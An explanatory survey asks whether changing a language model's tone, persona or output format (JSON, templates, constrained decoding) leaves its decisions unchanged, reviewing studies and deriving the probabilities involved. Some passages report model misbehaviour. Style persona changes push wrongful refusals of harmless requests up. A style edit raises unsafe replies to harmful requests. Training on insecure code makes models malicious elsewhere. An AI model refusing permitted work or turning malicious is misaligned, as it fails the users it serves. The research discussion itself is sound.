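# Can a change in how an AI model presents its output leave its decisions unchanged?

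## What a presentation-only change is and what neutrality would mean

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. People who use these models or build products on them often want the same reply in another form, such as a table, a shorter version, a friendlier tone, a lawyer's voice, or a notation that other software can read. A presentation-only change is intended to alter the form of a model's output (its format, tone, persona, template or layout) but not its content. The decision is the answer the model gives, the option it chooses, whether it refuses, or the action it takes. Many developers and users assume that they can restyle the output without changing the decision.

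OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, states the assumption on its help page for the chatbot's personality settings, a menu of styles such as Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. According to the company, ChatGPT keeps the same abilities and the same safety rules whichever personality a user picks, and the setting affects only its way of communicating. OpenAI also writes in *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a companion page on settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and headings, that users can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe".

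Read strictly, this covers abilities and rules, not individual answers. The company's own sample replies show why the difference matters. All seven styles agree that ants farm fungi. But when asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the Cynical style answers "yes, technically" and the Candid style "not really". When a user who has waited an hour for someone to answer a message asks whether they are overthinking it, Professional says yes, while Efficient gives no verdict and replies that nothing follows without more data. These are single replies on a help page, probably chosen to be vivid, and the same style might well answer differently on a second try. They are weak evidence, but they suggest that questions with a settled answer and questions of judgement may need separate treatment.

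### How a model writes

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the text, and the model computes again. If $x$ is everything the model received and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of its reply, the probability of the whole reply is

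$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

This procedure does not separate style from substance. The instruction to be warm is part of the same $x$ as the question, and a cheerful opening sentence or an opening brace is among the earlier tokens that every later token is conditioned on. The probability of the token that settles the matter ("yes", "C", "I can't") is therefore a function of all of these. The formula doesn't determine how much style affects that probability, or whether it does at all, so the effect has to be measured.

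A model's input usually has several parts, starting with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which most users never see. The system prompt may assign a persona, which is a character, role or manner ("you are a patient tutor"), though training can also instil one. The system prompt often sets an output format too. Structured output must follow a machine-readable format such as JSON, where each value is written next to its name inside curly braces, while freeform output has no required format. A response template is a fixed wording or layout for every answer, such as a verdict line followed by two reasons. Many models also write out intermediate steps before or beside the answer, and this written reasoning, or chain of thought, becomes part of the text on which later tokens depend.

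Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to compute its probabilities.

### Where a change of presentation can enter

Training is the earliest stage at which a developer can change how a model presents its output. A developer who wants a warmer model can fine-tune it on warm replies, and the new weights then produce every probability on every input, including inputs where warmth is irrelevant. Whether such training affects only style is an empirical question.

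A developer or user can also change the presentation through the prompt, leaving the weights as they were, by adding a line on tone, a persona, a format or a template. This is the easiest way to restyle a model and by far the most common subject of experiments. Its effect should end when the added text is removed.

Then there is token selection during generation. Constrained decoding means that software blocks, at each step, every token that would break the required format. If $A$ is the set of tokens that the format allows at some step, the software sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest:

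$$P'(t) = \frac{P(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} P(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A.$$

Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of opening its response to a request with an apology and a refusal, a 0.3 probability of opening with ordinary prose, and a 0.2 probability of opening with a curly brace. Requiring JSON removes the first two options and raises the probability of the brace to 1. If the format has a field for "cannot answer", the model can still refuse a few tokens later. If the format allows only the values "approve" and "reject", the model cannot refuse, so the formatting rule has restricted which decisions it can make.

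The last place a presentation change can enter is the finished text. A web page that turns asterisks into bold type, or a script that copies the fields of a reply into a table, works on text that already contains the decision. If the software only re-displays that text, without dropping or garbling anything, the decision stays the same on every input, and no experiment is needed to establish this. But if a second language model rewrites the reply, it draws new tokens from probabilities and can alter the decision. The guarantee also covers only the decision already made. If the restyled text goes back into the conversation, it becomes part of the next request and can affect later decisions.

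So the dispute is about changes made in training, in the request or in token selection. ChatGPT's personalities are among the disputed changes because their sample replies differ in wording, which displaying one finished text in different ways could not produce.

### Three strengths of neutrality

"The style did not change the decision" can mean at least three things, of very different strength. The strictest is that the decision probabilities are the same on every input. Write $s$ and $s'$ for two presentations, and let $P(d \mid x, s)$ be the probability that the model, given input $x$ under presentation $s$, arrives at decision $d$. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that amount to $d$. A change from $s$ to $s'$ is behaviourally neutral in the strict sense if

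$$P(d \mid x, s) = P(d \mid x, s') \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every decision } d,$$

or, in a more practical version, if the two sides never differ by more than a stated margin. This does not require similar replies. A Cynical and a Professional reply may have no sentence in common and the change can still be neutral, so long as the replies that amount to "yes" add up to the same total. Testing can refute strict neutrality with one solid counterexample but cannot establish it for every input. Re-display of finished text has it by construction.

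A weaker standard is that the model makes the same decision on each question, within run-to-run variation. The qualification is necessary because a model that draws its tokens at random can give different answers to the same prompt. If it answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.8, two runs will give different answers with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent of the time. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, sent each request to the model five times and got more than one answer in 42.3 percent of cases. A flip is a question on which the decision changes when only the presentation was meant to change. Since decisions can also change between identical runs, a single flip does not show that the presentation had an effect. The evidence is a flip rate higher than repetition alone produces. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of models that stand in for human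 survey respondents, compares the flip rate after rewriting a bulleted personal profile as a sentence with the flip rate between two runs of the same prompt.

A change can pass this test and still fail the strict one. For example, a model might refuse a certain kind of harmless request once in a thousand times under its original persona and five times in a thousand under a new one. Someone who tries a few hundred such requests under each persona may well see no difference. But a service that handles a million of them a day would go from about 1,000 wrongful refusals a day to about 5,000.

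The weakest standard, and the one that published comparisons most often report, is the same average score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in freeform output and gets 70 right. The developer then requires JSON, and the model again gets 70 right. Question by question, the results might look like this:

| | Right in JSON | Wrong in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in freeform** | 60 | 10 |
| **Wrong in freeform** | 10 | 20 |

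If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong answers become right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 results have changed. This may not matter for a leaderboard, but it matters to the ten people who would have received a correct answer before the change.

How far the score can mislead depends on its level. If accuracy is $a$ under one presentation and $b$ under the other, the share of questions that changed between right and wrong is at least $|a-b|$ and at most the smaller of $a+b$ and $2-a-b$. If accuracy is 70 percent both times, anywhere from none to 60 of the 100 questions could have changed, while at 99 percent no more than two could have. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which may have happened on the 20 questions that were wrong both times. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) cites a similar objection from Chatterjee and colleagues, that variation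 in accuracy cannot distinguish a model that is consistently wrong from one whose wrong answers depend on the template.

Real data show much the same pattern as the invented table. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded benchmark questions, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and compared each model's answer to the original wording with its majority answer over all the wordings. They always took the most probable token to avoid random sampling. They varied wording rather than output format, so this is a parallel and not a direct test. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 percent with the original wording and 38.4 percent by majority, but the outcome differed on 13.9 percent of the questions.

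Some of that movement is between answering wrongly and not answering. Responses on SimpleQA were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, scored 1.1 percent with the original wording and 0.6 percent by majority, so at most 1.7 percent of the questions can have involved a correct answer. The outcome changed on 21.8 percent, so nearly all of those changes must be between incorrect and not attempted. Whether to answer is also a decision, but accuracy does not distinguish a wrong answer from no answer.

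A good score does not guarantee stability either. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) used Meta's Llama 3 70B on a medical-records task and found that prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. Statistical tests exist for the two weaker standards, and passing them requires more than finding no significant difference.

### Where the worry came from, and how it stands

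The worry spread with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Its results varied drastically with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of the examples in it, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), an overview of the company's models. In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues published a large test of layout alone, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the layout of the prompt, for example by writing "Passage" or "PASSAGE", putting a colon or a line break after it, or marking options with letters or Roman numerals. To a person these prompts mean the same. For each task the researchers drew ten layouts at random and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from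 Meta. A wider search with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, over 320 layouts, gave a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples in the prompt, and training on instructions.

This study varied how the question looks, not how the answer should look. It is still relevant to presentation because the change is part of the request, as an instruction about tone or format would be, and because it is hard to think of a change that carries less meaning.

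Three years later, the finding still holds in a reduced form. The closest repeat, *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025), reused the same kinds of layout change and the same criteria for choosing tasks. On ten tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, a large open model, against 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On individual tasks, the spread for the two large models could still reach 8 to 10 points.

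Models that reason at length before answering look steadier still. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: the bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with only the letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and an equivalence test showed that the scores of both GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points across all prompts. Given GPT-5's scores, the bound above implies that at most 2.6 percent of its results changed between the bare question and the letter-only prompt. The test could not show equivalence for two small models, which scored around 60 percent.

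Part of the original effect probably did not come from the models' decisions. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which marks right answers wrong when they are in an unexpected form. With automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B on a science benchmark ranged from 25 to 90 percent across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

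Mehta found the same trouble with required output formats. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was told to answer in JSON, it opened 85.3 percent of its replies with a code-block marker. The scoring program could read only 2.8 percent of all replies, and accuracy was 0.7 percent. Across five output formats, accuracy varied by an average of 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for the larger Qwen-2.5-72B. An unreadable reply is a failure for the software that has to use it, but not a change in the model's decision.

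Better scoring does not eliminate the problem, though. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73 percent of the questions, which they take as a sign of robustness. The rest, about one question in four, changed between right and wrong at least once, although 12 templates give more opportunities for that than two. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 52 percent.

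Other evidence points the other way on size. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters to separate the solved examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by 18 to 29 points in three open models, and Llama 3.1 70B was no steadier than the 8B version. GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?". Its mean across the separators was 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Because most separators had little effect on GPT-4o's accuracy and one lowered it sharply, an average over a handful of layouts could easily have missed the drop.

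Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested the newest models in these retests, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eliav gave five models the same material as markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists), bare lines, prose or a table. When the models had to follow up to 160 rules at once, format mostly made little difference, although one open model did reliably better with plain text. All five stopped producing perfect replies by 80 rules, whatever the format. When looking up facts in a long document, the models scored near the maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, scores varied more by format, by 48 points in one model at 128,000 tokens, and the best format for one model could be the worst for another. Format seems to matter most when a model is close to its limit.

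Training models to be less sensitive to phrasing has had modest success, at least in small models. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on many phrasings of each task. Results improved, but the gap between the best and worst prompts remained at 40 to 57 percent of performance. A related thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), helps explain why averages hide so much of this variation. It attributed 54 percent of the variation in results on individual examples to the interaction between the template and the example. A single template was rarely the best or the worst across all examples. Because a phrasing that helps with one question can hurt with another, 20 results can change while the overall score stays the same.

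## Three answers and the reasoning behind each

After these results, few people doubt that the layout of a prompt can change a model's answers, but they disagree about what this implies for the form of its output. Some hold that form and decision are separable, so any influence of one on the other is a defect that better models won't have. Others hold that the form is always part of how the model decides. A third view is that the effect depends on when the form is imposed and how much capacity the model has to spare. Few researchers defend any of these positions outright. Most of the arguments come from people with a narrower aim, such as getting valid JSON out of a model, and some of them argue well for a view that their own data count against.

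### Form as separate from content

The case for separating presentation from decisions is that changing an answer's format need not change the answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a format requirement as "a pure transduction", a rule-based conversion of one string into another, which should not affect performance. Suppose the answer to an exam question is C. The reply can be "The answer is C" or `{"answer": "C"}`, and a short program can convert either into the other without knowing anything about the question. So if a model gets the question right in prose and wrong in JSON, the fault is in the model, and a more competent model would not have it. Lee and colleagues presented unchanged performance as an expectation to test, and many of the models they tested did not meet it.

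The argument works best for notations. Tone is harder, because no short program turns a cynical reply into a friendly one and back. A friendly reply may contain encouragement, or a question to the user, that the cynical one lacks. OpenAI says on its help page that a personality only guides how ChatGPT communicates, but on the same page it defines a personality as a combination of "traits, voice, and behavior". It also tells users to expect trade-offs and likely outcomes from the Friendly style, and risks and gaps from the Candid one. These styles therefore differ in what they mention. OpenAI does limit the setting, in that if a user who has selected Friendly asks for code or a draft email, the style of the result should follow the request and not the personality.

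There is also evidence from inside models, and it does concern tone. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, looked for style in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They took 10,000 harmless instructions and ran each one twice, once plain and once with a system prompt asking for a style. At each layer of the network they subtracted the plain activations from the styled ones, averaged the differences over all the instructions, and scaled the result to length one. This gave one candidate direction per layer. GPT-4 then judged which candidate, $\hat r$, produced the style best. Finally, Xu and Sheng edited every weight matrix $W$ that writes into the model's running internal state:

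$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W.$$

The edit multiplies the component of the matrix's output along the style direction by $1+\alpha$ and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. The best values of $\alpha$ were between 1.1 and 1.4, which slightly more than doubled the style component. The edited model then writes in the style without being instructed to.

Xu and Sheng edited Llama 3 8B to reply in each of eight styles (happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap). On average, the edited model kept to the style in 95 percent of its replies, compared with 99 percent for the unedited model with a style prompt. Editing did better only when they mixed two styles, though they write that it yields substantially higher adherence than system prompts do. GPT-4 rated the quality of the edited model's replies at 7.13 out of 10 on average, against 7.62 for the unedited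 model with a style prompt and 7.89 without one. After editing, accuracy on MMLU fell by half a point, to 68.8 percent, and the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell by 3.4 points, to 55.6 percent. The share of unsafe replies to harmful requests rose from 5 to 7 percent.

An edit along one direction that leaves knowledge almost intact supports separation, but it is weaker evidence about decisions. The half-point drop in MMLU is a difference between averages, and by the bound given earlier, between 0.5 and 62 percent of the answers could have changed between right and wrong. Xu and Sheng suggest that the drop on TruthfulQA reflects a greater willingness to make confident but unverified statements, which is a change in what the model asserts. The direction also captures everything that the style prompt changes on average, and some of these prompts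 ask for more than a tone. The prompt for a pessimistic style, which Xu and Sheng used in the mixtures, tells the model that it thinks human existence is meaningless, so a model that follows it will give more pessimistic advice as well as write in a gloomier tone.

Xu and Sheng observed that when a request was harmful, the edited model often gave a short stock refusal and the style disappeared. They guess that the internal signal for refusal is so large that it overwhelms the one for style. If so, the decision to refuse survived the change of style, which fits the first view. But the decision also suppressed the style, so the two were not independent.

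Developers can also argue for separation on grounds of character. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It allows Claude to be more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical discussion, but Claude's character and values should stay stable. Anthropic compares this to people, who keep the same nature even if they adjust "their style, language, or content depending on who they are speaking to". The comparison is plausible, since a doctor who jokes with one patient and is formal with the next may well prescribe both the same drug.

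Three details limit what the passage can support. Anthropic words the main claim as a hope ("we hope that its core identity remains the same"), and a page later it calls its training methods "imperfect and imprecise". The passage also lists content among the things that may vary. Finally, stable values don't guarantee stable decisions, because someone with fixed values can still answer a close question differently on two occasions. The passage is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for, but only measurement can show whether Claude's decisions stay the same when its tone changes.

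### Form as part of the decision

The second view starts from the way a model produces text. Split the input into the question $q$ and the requested presentation $f$. Let $r$ be whatever the model writes before it reaches the decision $d$, which may be ten lines of working, a greeting, an opening brace, or nothing. Summing over every possible $r$ gives

$$p(d \mid q, f) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q, f)\; p(d \mid q, f, r).$$

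This is the law of total probability, so it holds for every model and every format. The presentation $f$ appears in both factors, so changing it can change either one.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the first factor. Suppose a model solves a logic puzzle 90 percent of the time when it works through all the clues and 50 percent of the time when it takes a shortcut. In freeform output it does the full working on 80 percent of its runs, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 percent. When asked for a compact JSON object, it does the full working on only 40 percent, and its accuracy drops to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66 percent. Its accuracy with each method is unchanged, but it uses the better one less often. This is a realistic worry, since Lee and colleagues found that structured replies are mostly shorter than freeform ones.

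The second factor covers cases where the reasoning is the same but the verdict differs. Suppose a model assessing a loan application has written that the income is sufficient but a bank statement is missing. In freeform output, it would probably ask for the statement next. If a response template requires the word "Verdict" followed by "approve" or "reject", the model has to choose one based on the same reasoning. After the same two observations, a model told to write as a cautious compliance officer may also be more likely to reject the application than one told to write as an eager salesman.

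Strict neutrality follows if neither factor depends on $f$. The two effects could also cancel out on a particular question, but it would be a strange coincidence if they did so on every question. The formula shows two places where $f$ can have an influence, but doesn't prove that it has any. The claim that it always does needs a further premise, that a network which passes the question and the style instruction through the same weights will hardly ever produce exactly equal probabilities under two instructions. This seems safe to assume. The second view is then easy to defend by the strict standard, and the question worth arguing about is how large the effect is.

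#### What blocking tokens does to the probabilities

With constrained decoding, also called masking, the change in probabilities is a matter of arithmetic. Let $A_i$ be the set of tokens that the format allows at step $i$, and $y_{<i}$ the text so far. Multiplying the rescaled probabilities from every step gives the probability of a complete valid reply $y$:

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \prod_{i} \frac{P(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\sum_{u \in A_i} P(u \mid y_{<i})}.$$

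One might expect this to equal the model's own distribution restricted to valid replies, which is

$$P(y \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{y' \text{ valid}} P(y')}.$$

A developer could obtain the second distribution by letting the model write freely and throwing away every reply that breaks the format. It generally differs from the first distribution.

Suppose the model begins its reply with token A with probability 0.9 and with token B with probability 0.1. It would go on to a valid ending 10 percent of the time after A and 90 percent of the time after B. Valid replies that begin with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and those that begin with B have 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so valid replies are split 50/50. Step-by-step masking changes the split to 90/10. Both tokens can still lead to a valid ending, so the software blocks neither at the first step, and A comes up 90 percent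 of the time. The software blocks invalid continuations only after that, which forces every reply that begins with A into endings the model would otherwise have produced 10 percent of the time.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, worked out what the software would have to do to get the exact distribution. It should choose the next token $t$ with probability proportional to

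$$P(t \mid y_{<i}) \cdot c(y_{<i}, t),$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model, left to write freely after $t$, would end up with a valid reply. Park and colleagues call $c$ the expected future grammaticality. Masking amounts to treating $c$ as 1 whenever it is above zero, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance of a valid ending counts as much as one that is certain to reach it.

They showed the effect with Mixtral, an open model, by asking it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar, a formal set of rules for valid output, that accepted every five-digit string starting with 1 but only one starting with 0, namely 00000. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit. Once it started with 0, the software forced it to finish 00000, which breaks the instruction. Under masking,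 only 30 percent of the strings ended in 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that readers can check by hand. If the model assigns every five-digit string the same probability, each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

It is tempting to conclude that masking is the biased procedure and exact conditioning the neutral one. For decisions, this depends on where in the text the decision falls. Suppose that A and B in the first example are the decision, "approve" and "reject". In freeform output the model approves 90 percent of the time. Masking keeps that at 90 percent, and exact conditioning moves it to 50. By Bayes' rule,

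$$P(d \mid \text{valid}) = P(d)\,\frac{P(\text{valid} \mid d)}{P(\text{valid})},$$

so exact conditioning preserves the decision probabilities only if every decision is equally likely to come out in valid form. A developer who uses no masking and simply retries until the reply is readable runs into the same problem. When the decision comes at the end, as in the string of digits, masking can do the damage. Neither procedure is neutral by construction.

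Exact conditioning also takes a lot of computation, because $c$ depends on every way the reply might continue. Attempts to approximate it are called grammar-aligned decoding. Park and colleagues' method starts as ordinary masking and corrects its estimates of $c$ after each sample. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor of $c$ on 1,000 free completions per grammar, using information that the masking software already tracks. They report a distribution four to five times closer to the exact one than masking achieves (measured by KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far apart two distributions are), at no more than 1.25 times the running time. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the masking and trains the model under it, with rewards for the finished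 output. All three methods address token selection. They don't address any effect the request for a format has already had on the model's reasoning, and Lee and colleagues attribute most of the measured loss to that request.

#### What a manner of speaking implies

The argument about personas doesn't depend on any format. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from the fact that a model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text by all kinds of people. To predict well, it has to learn how different characters write and what else they tend to do. Later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. For any training example in which the model gives reply $y$ to input $x$, they suggest asking "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on that example will make the Assistant more like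 that character in other ways too.

One of their examples is close to a pure change of style. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. The bird names have nothing to do with the number of states, but someone who uses them is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century and would therefore give that number. If old-fashioned vocabulary can change a factual answer, a warm, blunt or legalistic manner might also bring the habits of people who write that way, including how readily they agree, how much they hedge and what they decline to do.

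The same theory implies a limit to this. Researchers had found that models trained to write insecure computer code became malicious in unrelated conversations. When they changed the training prompts to have the user explicitly ask for insecure code, the effect went away. Marks and colleagues explain that code written on request is no longer evidence of bad character. By the same reasoning, a cheerful reply should imply less about the Assistant's character when the user asked for cheerfulness. A style set by instruction might therefore bring fewer other traits with it than one instilled by training. This fits Anthropic's constitution, which describes a stable Assistant that can vary its tone. Marks and colleagues are unsure, however, how complete the theory is.

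### The reply from clear decisions

Someone who believes in separation can accept nearly all of this and answer that a changed computation need not mean a changed decision. Log-odds are the usual way to make this precise. If a decision has probability $p$, its log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at even odds and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Suppose a new tone adds 0.4 to the log-odds of "yes". A model at 50 percent moves to about 60 percent, while a model at 99 percent moves only to about 99.3. If the tone subtracts 0.4 instead, the 50 percent answer falls to about 40 percent and the 99 percent answer to about 98.5. Bringing the 99 percent answer down to even odds would take a shift of about 4.6, more than eleven times as large.

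This reply is strong where the decision is clear, as many decisions people care about are. It would explain why the ChatGPT personalities split on the raccoon question but not on the question about ants. It can also be tested, because if it is right, flips should cluster on questions where the model's decision was already unstable.

But the reply holds only for the middle standard of neutrality, which requires the same decision on each question, and not for the strict one. A shift of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 wherever they start, so even very rare wrongful refusals would become about 50% more common. The reply also assumes that the shift is small. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that, and a persona with a whole character attached, or a template with no room for "I don't know", could easily produce a shift of 4 or 5.

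### Timing and spare capacity

The third view is that each camp is right about different cases. Lee and colleagues come closest to stating it, though only for accuracy and writing quality. They attribute the loss to the model having to reason and format in the same stretch of text. This suggests the loss could be avoided by letting the model finish reasoning before it formats its answer, or by using a model that can do both at once.

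The part about timing has a simple proof. In two-pass generation the model first answers the bare question, so the answer $a$ comes from $p(a \mid q)$, where $f$ does not appear. A second step then puts $a$ into the required format. If that step garbles the decision with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\bigl|\,p(d \mid q, f) - p(d \mid q)\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every decision } d,$$

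because the two decisions can differ only on runs where the second step went wrong. This is strict neutrality within a stated margin, and it holds however elaborate the format is. The developer still has to find out how large $\varepsilon$ is, and a second step that reconsiders the question instead of copying the answer could make it large.

Models that reason at length before they reply offer a looser version of the same thing. They typically see the format request from the start, so $f$ remains in both factors of the sum. The hope is that $r$ hardly depends on the format, and that a long $r$ largely determines the decision, so that $p(d \mid q, f, r)$ is close to 0 or 1 whatever $f$ is. Lee and colleagues found that very few sentences in such reasoning mention the format, which is consistent with $r$ hardly depending on it, but the format could still influence the reasoning without being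 mentioned.

The capacity argument relies on the fact that a language model normally has a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that has to track open brackets, field names and escape characters while it solves an equation must do more with the same computation. For an extreme case, Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of possible outputs, with no room for intermediate steps, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. A format that allows only a one-word answer can therefore put some problems out of reach for any such model, however well trained. The proof doesn't apply to a JSON object with a field for reasoning, or to questions of taste.

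The weak point of this view is that nobody measures capacity directly, so any loss of accuracy in JSON can be blamed on a lack of spare capacity. To be testable, the view has to predict in advance that losses grow with the difficulty of the task and shrink in stronger models. Eliav's finding that format mattered most near a model's limits fits this prediction. But Su and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama was no steadier than the 8-billion version, which doesn't fit, at least if size is a fair stand-in for capacity.

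Practice with structured output is another possible explanation. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in three recent closed models, but they could not tell whether scale or specific training on structured output was the reason, because outsiders can't inspect these models. One of the three kept its accuracy when software enforced JSON but lost a great deal when software enforced XML. Familiarity with JSON seems to explain that difference better than general spare capacity does.

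Capacity is also an odd remedy for questions that have no right answer. A stronger model is more likely to get an equation right in any format, because the equation has a solution. The question of which of two job offers a user should take has no such solution to keep the model's answer the same across formats. If Marks and colleagues are right about personas, more capable models might even change their answers more, since they would play the assigned character more faithfully.

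### What each view predicts

Some of the disputed points separate the three views better than others. A small model that loses accuracy in JSON is consistent with all three, since it is incompetent on the first view, influenced by the format on the second and overloaded on the third. A strong model with plenty of room to reason is a better test, especially on questions without a right answer. A change in its choices on such questions would count against the first view and show that spare capacity is not enough to prevent such changes. If strong models kept the same choice probabilities within a narrow margin across many tones and formats, the second view would survive only in its strict form, which matters little in practice. For choices, refusals and style training, the predictions in the last column extend an argument that Lee and colleagues made about other tasks.

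| Disputed point | If form is separate | If form takes part | If it depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under required formats | No loss in a competent model, provided the format has room for the answer and the scoring is fair | Some gain or loss in every model, including the best | Losses in models near their limit or with no room to reason, and little elsewhere |
| Choices with no right answer | The same choices in different words | The largest shifts of all, because the odds are often near even | Shifts even in strong models, unless the model chooses before it sees the form |
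| Refusals under personas | The model refuses the same requests, more or less politely | Refusal rates follow the habits of the character | Clear cases stay put and borderline ones move |
| Side effects of style training | Only the style changes | Other habits of people with that style come along | Side effects are likely, since training comes before every decision |
| Layout of written reasoning | No change if the same steps appear | Order and layout both change the answer | Putting the answer before the reasoning does harm, while mere layout matters little to a strong model |
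| Formatting after the decision | No change | No change if software only re-displays the text, but a model that rewrites it can decide afresh | No change beyond copying errors |

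## Do required output formats lower accuracy?

Accuracy is the easiest of the disputed points to measure, because the questions have right answers. Researchers have also studied it the longest, starting with a 2024 dispute over how to fairly compare freeform and structured output.

### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Three of the tasks require reasoning: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), Last Letter (join the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (work out who holds what after a series of swaps). In four others, the model chooses a label. The models answered in freeform text, in JSON, XML or YAML when asked to, and in JSON mode, a provider setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. The required object had just two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the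 answer.

On the reasoning tasks, accuracy mostly fell as the format became stricter. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1 percent in freeform text, 64.7 percent when asked for any JSON, and 48.9 percent when asked for the specific two-field object. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 76.0 to 74.7 to 49.3 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89 percent throughout. Claude 3 Haiku fell most, from 86.5 to 23.4 percent with the two-field object. But Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60 percent of Haiku's JSON replies on this task, so unreadable replies, rather than wrong arithmetic, may explain much of that fall.

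On the labelling tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat freeform text. It helped Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably in picking a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces errors.

Will Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and found that accuracy rose slightly with structured generation, from 77 to 78 percent on GSM8K, from 73 to 77 percent on Last Letter and from 41 to 44 percent on Shuffled Objects. His reply, *Say What You Mean*, appeared on the blog of .txt, a company that sells structured generation.

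Kurt's most serious objection concerns the prompts. One of the recorded JSON-mode prompts for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. The freeform prompt gave the wording of the expected reply. A low score with such an unclear JSON-mode prompt is weak evidence that JSON lowers accuracy. Another problem is that GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning on this task.

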